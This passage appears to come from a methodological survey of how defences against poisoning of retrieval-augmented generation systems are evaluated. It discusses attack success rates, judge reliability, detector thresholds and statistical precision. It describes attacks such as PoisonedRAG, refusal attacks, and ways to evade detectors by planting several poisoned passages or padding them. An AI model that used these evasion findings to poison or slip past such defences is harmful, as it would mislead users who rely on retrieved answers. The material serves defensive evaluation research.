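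The large differences in ASR keep their direction whether answers are scored by string matching or by the judge, but a small one changes sign, although Dekel and colleagues conclude that the relative performance of the defences stays the same. On Natural Questions, Discern&Answer, a defence that prompts a model to pick out the reliable documents, has a slightly lower ASR than the undefended system by string matching (38% against 41%) and a slightly higher one by the judge (54% against 53%).

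In another experiment, they replaced Llama with Qwen3, which produces longer outputs because it writes out its reasoning before answering, and scored it by string matching. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the undefended system had an accuracy of 80% and an ASR of 81%, so at least 61% of the outputs must have contained both the right answer and the target. For Llama on the same dataset, the two rates were 54% and 47%, so the overlap could have been as low as 1%. The scored text probably included Qwen3's reasoning, which compares both candidate answers.

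Older evidence for string matching has the same limitation. Zou and colleagues found only a few cases in which it disagreed with human evaluation, and *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports close agreement. Both papers used these comparisons to check attack success rates, so they provide little evidence about how well string matching works on the long explanations that TrustRAG writes.

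### How reliable the judge is

Papers on attacks usually report high agreement between judges and people. For *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labelled 300 answers, and the judge agreed with their majority on 285. On HotpotQA, the judge counted 78 successful attacks in 100 and the researchers counted 75. The judge had accepted five failed attacks and missed two successful ones, so its errors partly cancelled in the total.

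Such errors don't cancel when evaluators count prevented and introduced failures. Suppose that a share e of labels is wrong, that the errors are independent, and that a defence changes the wording of an answer but not whether it endorses the target. The two labels will then differ with probability

2e(1 − e).

At ToxicRAG's error rate of 5%, the chance that exactly one of two judgements is wrong is 9.5% if errors are independent. On 100 questions where nothing really changed, an evaluator would therefore expect nine or ten apparent changes, about half of them counted as introduced failures. Errors on similar answers will often coincide, which lowers this figure, but a small count of introduced failures still needs a manual check.

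Dahal and Xiong tested their judge on harder material. They labelled 100 answers themselves without seeing which system had produced them, and deliberately included many TrustRAG answers, changed labels and cases on which the judge was uncertain. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

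| Label | Judge uncertain | Agreement on the rest | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target endorsed | 26 of 95 | 64 of 69 | 0.74 |
| Answer correct | 30 of 98 | 50 of 68 | 0.40 |
| Abstained | 28 of 99 | 67 of 71 | 0.72 |

When the judge gives a definite verdict on endorsement, it is usually right. Its verdicts on correctness are much less reliable. Agreement on correctness is 74%, but the kappa implies that chance alone would produce about 56%. Difficult answers are overrepresented in the sample, so the judge probably does better on ordinary ones. However, the difficult answers determine whether TrustRAG or KeywordAgg ranks higher.

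Evaluators need two samples for human review. A random sample estimates the judge's error rate across all answers. It should include answers from every defence, because a judge that handles short answers well may fail on long ones. The second sample should contain answers on which string matching and the judge disagree, because reviewing these finds the most errors for the effort.

Reported agreement also needs checking. Yu and colleagues found that people agreed with their judge on 98 of 100 answers. They write that in both exceptions the judge labelled the answer an endorsement while the annotators found it unclear, and conclude that their ASR may be slightly too high. But their table shows only one exception, in the opposite direction, so readers can't tell which way the judge errs.

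Rerunning the judge is a weaker test than comparing its verdicts with human labels. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a second run reproduced 99.1% of verdicts, but a judge can make the same mistake twice. The paper's manual review is better evidence, as it confirmed 98% of 150 verdicts. The paper also froze the judge's prompt before scoring the reported results, which prevents researchers from adjusting the prompt to favour their own method.

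### Counting uncertain answers both ways

Scoring rules often assign a definite result to an uncertain case without reporting the uncertainty. Logic Hijacking of RAG, for example, counts outputs that can't be parsed as failed attacks. In a comparison of defences, this rule would favour a defence that produces garbled answers.

A safer method is to count every uncertain answer first as negative and then as positive. If y of n answers receive a definite yes and u are uncertain, then

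y / n ≤ true rate ≤ (y + u) / n.

For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the judge found 11 endorsements and was uncertain about 10 answers, so the rate lies between 11% and 21%. For the undefended system, it lies between 35% and 44%. To bound the reduction, compare the most favourable case for each system with the least favourable case for the other:

35 − 21 ≤ reduction ≤ 44 − 11.

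TrustRAG therefore lowers endorsement by between 14 and 33 points, whatever the uncertain answers turn out to be. The same method gives these results for other pairs:

| Comparison (one poisoned passage) | Endorsement, first system (per cent) | Endorsement, second system (per cent) | First minus second (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: no defence and KeywordAgg | 35 to 44 | 34 to 47 | −12 to 10 |
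| HotpotQA: warning prompt and no defence | 61 to 71 | 35 to 44 | 17 to 36 |
| Natural Questions: KeywordAgg and TrustRAG | 20 to 33 | 7 to 18 | 2 to 26 |

TrustRAG still leads KeywordAgg on Natural Questions, though possibly by as little as two points. KeywordAgg could help or hurt on HotpotQA. These bounds account only for the uncertain labels, not for mistakes in the definite ones or the chance involved in choosing 100 questions.

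The alternative is to drop the uncertain answers, which produced TrustRAG's 14-point lead over KeywordAgg in the earlier comparison of poison budgets. This gives a reasonable estimate only if the dropped questions resemble the rest. They may not, since a judge is more likely to be uncertain about long or hedged answers.

The clean accuracy results show that a judge can determine little when most answers are uncertain. The table gives the judge's verdicts on the 200 clean HotpotQA questions.

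| System | Judged correct | Uncertain | Possible accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87 | 80 | 43.5 to 83.5 |
| TrustRAG | 29 | 147 | 14.5 to 88 |

Without an attack, TrustRAG's effect on accuracy could be anything from a loss of 69 points to a gain of 44.5. Dropping the uncertain answers would give accuracies of 73% without TrustRAG and 55% with it, an apparent loss of 18 points, but the 55% rests on only 53 of TrustRAG's 200 answers. Of the 87 questions that the undefended system answered correctly, the judge found that TrustRAG got 20 right and 5 wrong, and was undecided on the other 62. Dahal and Xiong rightly treat the effect as unresolved. People could settle it by labelling the 227 uncertain answers, which would take less than four hours at a minute each.

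### When abstaining counts as a success

A scoring rule that counts "I don't know" as a failed attack is right only for targeted attacks, which try to make the system give a specific wrong answer. In a refusal attack, "I don't know" means the attack succeeded.

Yu and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to look for contradictions between documents and to favour "I don't know" when it finds them. On poisoned questions from Natural Questions and SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34% to 24%, while the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 0 to 82%. If the attacker had wanted refusals, the same answers would have given an ASR of 82%. The defended system's two rates add up to 106%, so either some answers counted as both an abstention and an endorsement of the attacker's answer, or the rates cover different sets of answers.

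Evaluators should report abstentions with and without an attack, because a defence may abstain for reasons unrelated to poison. In Yu and colleagues' tests on five datasets, TrustRAG declined to answer an average of 27% of clean questions and only 12% of poisoned ones. On SciFact, it declined 46% of clean questions and 6% of poisoned ones, and the ASR was still 60%, so its abstentions withheld answers from ordinary users and gave almost no protection.

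It also helps to know whether the system had the evidence to answer. "I don't know" may be the best available response when no retrieved passage supports the correct answer, but when three passages support it, the system has missed an answer it could have given. Evaluators can report the two cases separately by counting the supporting passages for each question, as suggested earlier for measuring redundancy.

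### "Clean utility" as the share of questions answered

Cordon-MAS is designed to abstain often. One model converts the retrieved documents into short structured claims. Another compares the claims across sources and rejects suspicious ones, and a third checks whether enough remain to answer the question. The last model writes the answer from the approved claims, without access to the documents. Across five datasets, the average attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% without a defence.

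Yu and colleagues report a "clean utility" of 60% for this system and 100% for the undefended one. They define clean utility as the share of clean questions that the system answers, whether or not the answers are correct. A system that replied "K2" to everything would score 100%. To get ordinary accuracy, multiply by the share of answers that are correct:

accuracy = share answered × accuracy among answered questions.

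Yu and colleagues measured correctness on three of the datasets. All figures below are percentages, and the fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Dataset | Answered by Cordon-MAS | Correct among those answered | Correct among all questions | Correct without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74 | 86 | 64 | 46 |
| Natural Questions | 50 | 78 | 39 | 66 |
| MS-MARCO | 79 | 81 | 64 | 67 |

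Cordon-MAS reduces clean utility, the share of questions answered, by between 21 and 50 points. Accuracy rises by 18 points on SciFact but falls by 3 on MS-MARCO and 27 on Natural Questions. Clean utility therefore exaggerates the harm on all three datasets, including SciFact, where accuracy improved.

Yu and colleagues also estimate that, overall, about 49% of questions are answered correctly with the defence and 53% without it. They calculated the 49% by multiplying the average share answered on five datasets by the average correctness on three, and their 53% is lower than the 60% average in their own table. On the three datasets with both measurements, the averages are 56% with the defence and 60% without it. The difference is about four points in both cases, but neither pair of averages shows the loss on Natural Questions.

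The paper argues that the undefended system gives incorrect answers to 47% of questions without any warning. That figure appears to include partly correct answers. On the three datasets, the judge labelled 12% to 30% of the undefended answers incorrect and a further 20% to 24% partly correct. Cordon-MAS still does much better, giving incorrect answers to only about 3% or 4% of all questions. Evaluators who use a "partly correct" label should report it separately, since counting those answers as either correct or incorrect can change the comparison.

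Accuracy among answered questions can also be misleading. Cordon-MAS's 86% accuracy on SciFact covers only the questions it answered, while the undefended system's 46% covers all of them. If Cordon-MAS left mainly difficult questions unanswered, its accuracy would look higher even if the defence had improved none of its answers. An evaluator with a matched record can check this by scoring the undefended system on the same questions that Cordon-MAS answered.

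## Setting and comparing the thresholds of detectors

A system that abstains or removes passages when it suspects an attack needs a rule for when to act, usually a threshold on a suspicion score. Moving the threshold can change the results as much as replacing the detector, but Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations and found that 12 report no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

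### From a score to a decision

Suppose a detector scores the passages retrieved for ten questions, and a higher score means more suspicion. The four attacked questions score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The six clean ones score 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The detector flags every question above the threshold, which gives two error rates:

false-positive rate (FPR) = clean items flagged / all clean items

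miss rate = poisoned items not flagged / all poisoned items.

| Threshold | Attacked questions flagged | Miss rate | Clean questions flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 0% | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Each row shows the same detector at a different threshold. A miss rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate (FPR), because a detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

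The four attacked questions score higher than 6, 6, 5 and 3 of the six clean ones, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. This calculation uses no threshold, so the AUROC measures how well the detector ranks the questions but does not measure the decisions it will make.

Readers should also check what the rates count. Dahal and Xiong count questions, while Kumar and Sahaym count passages. If a system abstains whenever any of its k passages is flagged, and each clean passage has an independent probability f of a false alarm, then

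FPR per question = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If false alarms are independent, a passage-level FPR of 1% becomes 4.9% per question at k = 5, and 5% becomes 40% at k = 10. False alarms on the same question probably often occur together, which would lower these figures, but two detectors that both report an FPR of 5% may interrupt very different numbers of users.

### Calibrating on clean questions

An operator doesn't know what the next attack will look like, so the threshold has to be set using clean data. Dahal and Xiong set it in four steps.

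1. Retrieve passages from the clean corpus for a set of questions kept only for calibration, using the retriever and k of the real system. They used 500 questions.
2. Choose an FPR and set the threshold so that this share of the calibration questions scores above it. For 1% of 500 questions, the threshold lies between the fifth and sixth highest scores.
3. Freeze the threshold and measure the FPR on other clean questions. They used 200.
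4. Apply the same threshold to the attacked questions, for every attack and every poison budget.

A separate threshold was set for each dataset and each way of computing retrieval scores, but not for each poison budget. An operator knows which retriever the system runs but can't know how many passages an attacker will plant.

The third step matters because the FPR an evaluator aims for (the nominal FPR) is often not the one that results. A 1% threshold depends on the few clean questions with the most extreme scores. Measuring the FPR on a test set adds uncertainty, since two false alarms in 200 questions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Kumar and Sahaym set a perplexity filter to 1% using at most 200 clean passages, and it flagged 0.3% of clean passages on average over four corpora. They also set DRS (Directional Relative Shift), which looks for passages whose vectors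 deviate in directions where clean vectors hardly vary, to 1%, but it flagged 10.3%, possibly because they calibrated it on the top 50 passages for each question and then used it to screen the top ten, which match the question more closely.

Calibration data should resemble what the detector will see in use. Cheng and colleagues set the thresholds of their detector, RAGuard, from 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus. This is reasonable for the two tests of how predictable the wording is, but it can't work as described for the third, which flags passages that match the question unusually well. The cut-off for that test is the top 2.5% of the random texts. The fifteen best matches among 2.7 million passages will practically always exceed it, whether or not anyone has poisoned them, so the filter would remove everything. The reported false positive rate on Natural Questions without an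 attack is only 4.3%, so the experiments must have used some other reference. Clean passages retrieved for other questions would be suitable.

### A detector that fails when all the passages are poisoned

Dahal and Xiong tested six scores, but only two were useful with one poisoned passage. These were the score gap, which is large when one passage's retrieval score is far from the others, and the score dispersion, which is large when the scores are widely spread. The table shows how many target-positive answers the score-gap detector intercepted at a nominal FPR of 1%, with five passages retrieved.

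| Dataset | Answering model | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

The dispersion detector did the same on HotpotQA and almost the same on Natural Questions. Both detectors would have appeared nearly perfect in an evaluation on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage.

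An example with invented retrieval scores shows the cause. Suppose the five clean passages for a question score 1.02, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91. The largest gap between neighbours is 0.04, far below the calibrated threshold of 0.43 for HotpotQA. One poisoned passage with a score of 1.60 replaces the lowest-scoring clean passage and opens a gap of 0.58, so the detector abstains. Five poisoned passages that score between 1.54 and 1.60 replace all the clean ones and leave no gap larger than 0.06, so the detector does not abstain. On HotpotQA, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for every question at this budget, which left no clean scores for comparison.

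A looser threshold doesn't help. With five poisoned passages, none of the six detectors intercepted more than 4 of the 96 target-positive answers, even at an FPR of 20%. The AUROC of both the gap and the dispersion fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, so neither measure ranked the answers usefully any more.

Another of the six scores, the lowest retrieval score in the retrieved set, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, so it ranked practically every poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one. The rule evidently treated a low minimum as a sign of poison. But the minimum is the fifth-highest score in the corpus, and adding passages can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Reversing the rule would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong rightly decline to do this because it would fit the detector to the attack they were testing. A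 designer could legitimately flag both unusually low and unusually high values from the start, with both limits set on clean questions, and then test that version on new attacks.

The repetition with Mistral-7B is weaker evidence than it appears, because the detector uses only retrieval scores and the researchers kept the retriever, passages and thresholds the same. The detector therefore flagged the same questions for both models, and only the set of successful attacks changed. Their control for passage length is more informative. In the main experiments, the retriever read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each corpus passage but up to 512 of each poisoned one, which might have made the poisoned passages easier to distinguish. With a limit of 512 for both, the score-gap detector intercepted 65 of 66 target-positive answers with one poisoned passage and 0 of 95 with five. When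 they also switched from the dot product to cosine similarity, the counts were 61 of 63 and 0 of 97.

Even with a single planted passage, the score-gap detector's success depended on the attack and the retriever. Dahal and Xiong also built an attack whose planted passage is meant to work only when combined with a genuine one. In that test, the detector intercepted 10 of 27 target-positive answers, and none of 18 with a different retriever.

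This failure is serious for a defence that abstains. When poison fills the context, abstaining is one of the few safe responses left, and the attacker can evade the detector by planting more copies. Only budgets of one and five were tested, so the number of copies needed is unknown. An evaluator could find it by testing every budget from one to k with the threshold fixed.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) relies on the answering model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads the prompt, rather than on contrast between passages. It trains a small neural network on these activations to tell prompts that lead to the attacker's answer from prompts that lead to a correct one. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, it detected 98.9% of the poisoned responses with one poisoned passage in five and 97.7% with five, at an FPR of 2.2% both times. However, it needs access to the model's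 internals and examples of successful attacks, and its developers suggest collecting new examples as new attacks appear. The FPR covers only correct responses, so it doesn't show how often the detector would flag a wrong answer that no attack caused.

### Ten defences at the same false-positive rate

Comparing detectors at their own thresholds confuses how well each one ranks passages with how cautious its designers were. Kumar and Sahaym therefore ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages and reported the miss rate twice, first at each defence's own threshold and then at the threshold where it flags 5% of clean passages. Three of the ten defences are the same scorer, trained by Kumar and Sahaym, at three different thresholds, and one row represents all three here. The poisoned passages come from the PoisonedRAG attack, with five planted per question and ten candidates retrieved. All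 figures are percentages.

| Defence | Natural Questions: FPR | Missed | Missed at 5% FPR | Financial documents: FPR | Missed | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 6.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 30.9 |
| DRS | 15.4 | 85.4 | 97.0 | 9.4 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9 | 0.0 | no score | 66.5 | 0.9 | no score |
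| RAGDefender | 2.5 | 4.5 | no score | 11.9 | 8.1 | no score |
| Duplicate filter | 0.5 | 67.8 | no score | 15.0 | 78.8 | no score |
| Contradiction filter | 45.8 | 93.5 | not reported | 53.2 | 96.1 | not reported |
| The researchers' own scorer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

On Natural Questions, DRS misses fewer poisoned passages than the perplexity filter when each uses its own threshold, but only because it flags thirty times as many clean passages. When both thresholds are set to flag 5% of clean passages, DRS misses more poisoned passages than the filter. RAGuard's miss rate on financial documents doubles when its threshold is adjusted to lower its false positive rate from 10.4% to 5%.

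TrustRAG's first stage misses under 1% of the poison on financial documents, but it discards two thirds of the clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym suggest classing any result with a miss rate of zero and an FPR above one half as blocking, not detection, and this result is close enough to class the same way. The contradiction filter, modelled on ReliabilityRAG, is worse than flagging passages at random, since it removes about half of the clean passages and only 4% to 7% of the poison. ReliabilityRAG assumes that poison is in the minority, but here the five planted passages that agree on a false answer probably form the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other, so the filter keeps them.

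Half of the rows have no matched figure because those defences keep or remove passages without giving a score to which an evaluator could apply a threshold. An evaluator can still compare them fairly by setting the other detectors' thresholds to flag the same share of clean passages. For example, TrustRAG's first stage flags 14.9% of clean passages on Natural Questions, so the evaluator could set RAGuard and DRS to flag 14.9% too. This needs no new runs if the evaluator has saved every score.

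Each corpus has only 40 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The miss rates are low partly because the poison contains copied questions and other shortcuts. The researchers' scorer ranks first, but it missed 97.7% of the poison from an attacker who adapted to it, and they don't propose it as a defence.

### Good ranking with a useless threshold

A detector can rank passages well and still let nearly every poisoned one through, as the same scorer shows. The scorer estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned and, in its simplest version, flags the passage if that probability is 0.5 or above. On medical documents it made no errors until Kumar and Sahaym padded the short poisoned passages to normal length. They tried three kinds of padding (figures in per cent, except the AUROC).

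| Padding | AUROC | FPR at 0.5 | Missed at 0.5 | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean sentences | 0.880 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 57.0 |
| Clean sentences, words shuffled | 0.953 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 32.1 |
| Invented words | 0.999 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.0 |

In the last row, almost every poisoned passage scores higher than almost every clean one, yet the scorer misses 97.4% of the poisoned passages. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the clean passages score below 0.2 and all the poisoned ones score between 0.3 and 0.4, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 detects none of the poisoned passages.

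The FPR was 0.0% because the threshold was far above nearly all the clean scores, so the researchers could have lowered it without seeing any examples of the new poison. They tried this on another version of the scorer, whose threshold depends on the relative weights given to the two kinds of error. When they based the threshold on clean scores instead, the miss rate for poison padded with clean sentences fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the FPR rose by about 1.5 points. Changing the threshold helps only if the scorer still tends to score poison higher than clean text. After they removed both the copied question and the difference in length, the AUROC was 0.503 and the new threshold lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points. Dahal and Xiong had set their thresholds on clean data from the start, but their score-gap detector still failed once its AUROC had fallen to 0.46.

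An evaluator who reports AUROC, miss rate and FPR together can tell whether a detector is failing because of its threshold or its score. A high AUROC with a high miss rate means the threshold is wrong, whereas an AUROC near 0.5 means the score no longer carries any information about the poison.

Easy test data can also hide a bad threshold. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, every threshold in between gives the same decisions, so the test can't show which is best. Kumar and Sahaym compared three thresholds for their scorer in 26 combinations of corpus and attack, and in 12 of them all three gave the same decision on every passage.

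### How many alarms are real

Tan and colleagues summarise RevPRAG's performance as a detection rate of 98% with an FPR close to 1%. In a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean responses, 99% of the alarms from such a detector would be real. In use, poisoned questions are likely to be much rarer. If π is the attack prevalence, d the detection rate and f the FPR, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

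Suppose that 1 question in 1,000 is poisoned. Among 100,000 questions, a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate (FPR) correctly flags 98 of the 100 poisoned questions and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. The table repeats the calculation for other FPRs with the detection rate held at 98%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower that rate too.

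| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 98 | 6,993 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 98 | 999 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |

The first row is plausible. RevPRAG's FPR ranged from 0.1% to 7.0% across its fifteen main combinations of dataset and model, and it reached the top of that range on HotpotQA with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. RevPRAG has no threshold to adjust, because it gives each response the label of the most similar example in a stored set.

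For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%, and few evaluations could confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean questions to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%. With the 200 clean questions that Dahal and Xiong used, an evaluator could show only that it is below about 1.5%.

### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it abstains, the user loses whatever answer the system would have given, so

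clean cost = FPR per question × share of flagged clean questions that would have been answered correctly.

If a detector has an FPR of 1% and 80% of the answers it withholds on clean questions are correct, accuracy without attack falls by 0.8 points. In the example above, the system would withhold about 800 correct answers to stop 98 poisoned ones. The 80% should be measured on the flagged questions, which may not be typical. A score-gap detector, for instance, will tend to flag clean questions for which one genuine passage matches far better than the rest, and the system may answer those questions best.

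If the system drops only the suspicious passage, the others may still support the right answer. Cheng and colleagues measured the false positive rate and accuracy without an attack, and the two are only loosely related.

| Dataset | Filter | Clean passages flagged | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Perplexity | 19.7 | 100.0 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 20.5 | 74.2 |
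| HotpotQA | Perplexity | 21.7 | 99.0 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 33.1 | 86.5 |
| MS-MARCO | Perplexity | 20.5 | 99.8 |
| MS-MARCO | TrustRAG | 47.2 | 90.6 |

On Natural Questions, the two filters flag almost the same share of clean passages, but accuracy is 26 points lower with TrustRAG. TrustRAG also flags more than twice as many passages on MS-MARCO as on Natural Questions and has the higher accuracy there. An accuracy of 100% on Natural Questions is well above what other papers report even for undefended systems, so the scoring was probably lenient. Lenient scoring alone wouldn't explain the difference between the filters, though.

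One likely explanation is how the removed passages are spread over the questions. With five passages for each of 100 questions, an FPR of 20% means that the filter removes 100 of the 500 passages. It could remove one passage from every question, leaving four for each, or all five from 20 questions, leaving those with none. TrustRAG discards whole clusters of similar passages, so its removals are probably more concentrated on particular questions. Its later step, in which the model weighs the passages against its own knowledge, may also have changed some answers.

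For a filter, evaluators should therefore report both the FPR and the share of clean questions that still have at least one passage supporting the right answer after filtering. They should also state whether the system replaces the passages it removes. RAGuard retrieves fifteen passages and gives the model the best five that survive filtering, so it can remove several clean passages and still supply five.

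## Running all defences on the same inputs and testing the differences

RAGuard chooses its five passages from fifteen, so giving every defence the same five would leave it no replacements to choose from. But if each defence retrieves its own passages, a difference in the results could come from the passages instead of the defence. An evaluator has to decide which inputs to hold fixed, then check whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce.

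### Saving passages, versions and answers

The simplest way to keep the inputs identical is to retrieve once, save the results and give the same file to every defence. Dahal and Xiong did this with five passages per question, and Kumar and Sahaym with ten. Ideally the file holds more passages than the answering model will read, in ranked order and with their retrieval scores, so that RAGuard can draw replacements and a detector can calculate the gaps between scores. Saved passages also allow later checks without repeating the retrieval. Dahal and Xiong gave theirs to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found the target answer in 57 of 100 HotpotQA responses with one poisoned passage, compared with 60 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

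Research code often changes after publication, so evaluators should record the exact revision of every repository they use. Both papers list the same revisions of TrustRAG and PoisonedRAG, so a code update can't explain any disagreement between the papers. For a model that runs on a company's servers, evaluators can record a dated version instead, such as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini that Dahal and Xiong used as their judge. The company can still withdraw that version, whereas evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

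Each defence should have the same opportunity to tune its settings on questions kept out of the test. Kumar and Sahaym split the 100 questions for each corpus into 40 for training, 20 for calibration and 40 for testing. TrustRAG's first stage did not use the calibration questions because its two cut-offs are fixed at 0.88 and 0.25, and with those it discarded two thirds of the clean passages from financial documents. Other cut-offs might have worked better, but the result would no longer describe the published defence, so it is best to report both versions. Dekel and colleagues ran two competing defences with the settings from those defences' original papers. This matters little here because their own method, SDAG, has no threshold to tune, but the comparison would be unfair if a new defence had been tuned on the test corpus and its rivals on a different one.

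Dahal and Xiong store the raw answers, the automatic labels, the judge's labels and the human corrections in separate files, so they can apply a new scoring rule without losing the old results.

### What changes when a defence is adapted

A defence usually needs an adapter to run on saved passages. The adapter is code that connects the defence to the common inputs and answering model. Dahal and Xiong kept the core of TrustRAG and RobustRAG but standardised the inputs, the calls to the model, the decoding settings and the scoring. This makes it easier to attribute a difference to the defences' methods, but the results no longer show exactly how the released systems would perform. The adapters also worked only with Llama models, so they could not repeat this part of the comparison with Mistral-7B.

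Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of seven published defences and checked two of them against the released code. The table gives the percentage of passages that the released filters removed from PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions set, with the question included in each poisoned passage.

| Released filter | Passages supplied | Poison removed | Clean passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | five clean and five poisoned | 99.6 | 12.2 |
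| TrustRAG, first stage | top five of those ten | 99.0 | 9.5 |
| RAGDefender | five clean and five poisoned | 88.4 | 5.2 |
| RAGDefender | top five of those ten | 71.4 | 23.8 |

Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's first stage missed none of the poison, close to the released code's 0.4%. Their version of RAGDefender missed 4.5%, compared with 11.6% for the released code, although the two tests used different retrievers and numbers of questions.

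The choice of common input made a larger difference. RAGDefender's own code filters the top five passages, and on those it removed 17 points less poison than on the set of ten. Giving every defence ten passages would therefore overstate how much poison RAGDefender removes in its normal set-up. The 23.8% for clean passages is much less certain, because the top five contained only about 21 clean passages across all 100 questions.

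The released code may differ from the system in the paper. RAGDefender's code uses a small model to turn passages into vectors, but the results in its paper come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before adapting a defence, an evaluator should run the released version on one dataset from the original paper and check whether it reproduces the published result.

A common interface also limits which defences can be compared. Kumar and Sahaym compared systems that keep or discard each passage, so they left out RobustRAG, which doesn't filter passages this way.

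### Three misleading results and their causes

Dahal and Xiong's adapter was saving only the first line of each KeywordAgg response, an error they could have detected from the results alone. With five poisoned passages, the HotpotQA context held no genuine evidence, so KeywordAgg had only poisoned content to count. Yet the attacker's target answer appeared in only 26 of the 100 saved responses, when the correct count was 91. They repaired 290 responses from their logs without running the model again.

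Reading a few saved answers would also expose this kind of fault. In a separate set of 200 clean questions, KeywordAgg abstained on 86. For 90 of the other 114, the saved answer was only an introductory phrase ending in a colon. This may explain many of the judge's uncertain verdicts on KeywordAgg's answers to clean questions.

In an early draft of their paper, Kumar and Sahaym reported that the detector DRS caught almost all the poison but also flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages, although they had set its threshold to flag 1%. DRS flags vectors that deviate in directions where clean vectors hardly vary. The vectors had 384 dimensions, but they had estimated these directions from only 199 clean documents.

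A detector fitted to fewer clean vectors than there are dimensions will treat ordinary clean passages as suspicious. For example, any two points in a room lie on a straight line, so a detector fitted to two clean points would find no variation away from that line and would treat almost any third point as abnormal. Similarly, 199 vectors can vary in at most 198 directions, which leaves at least 186 of the 384 with no variation.

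The corrected version uses the top 50 clean passages for each of 20 calibration questions, half of them to find the directions and half to set the threshold. The false-positive rate fell to 3.5% on medical documents and from 98.5% to 15.4% on Natural Questions. DRS now missed 70% of the medical poison, so it had appeared strong because it was blocking nearly everything.

When Zhang and colleagues compared RSB with earlier work, they used the attack's own code and measured a success rate of 62% for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. About 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned in both studies, so retrieval did not cause the difference. PaLM 2, the original answering model, was no longer available, so Zhang and colleagues tried several other models for writing the poisoned passages and for answering. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

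| Model that wrote the poison | GPT-4o-mini answering | GPT-4.1-mini answering | GPT-4 answering | GPT-4.1 answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (RSB's default) | 62 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73 | 72 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 84 |

With GPT-4o-mini answering, using poison written by GPT-4.1 raised the attack success rate by 22 points. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poison, changing the answering model moved the rate by only 3 points. Among the models tested, the model that wrote the poison therefore explains more of the gap than the answering model. No combination reached 97%. The rest of the gap may come from PaLM 2, the choice of questions or the scoring method, since Zou and colleagues used string matching and RSB used a judge.

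Cost was one reason for the weaker default. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running the attack on Natural Questions costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4. All the defences in RSB faced the same weaker poison, so the comparison is still fair, but the attack success rates are probably lower than they would be with stronger poison.

### How precise is 60 out of 100?

Even a faultless run gives only an estimate, because another 100 questions would give a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, draws on statistical theory and experimental design to help researchers quantify the precision of language-model evaluations. For a single rate, such as an ASR, Dahal and Xiong use the Wilson interval. If x of n answers are target-positive, then

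centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 60 of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 69%. The procedure is designed so that about 95% of such intervals, over many repeated samples, contain the true rate.

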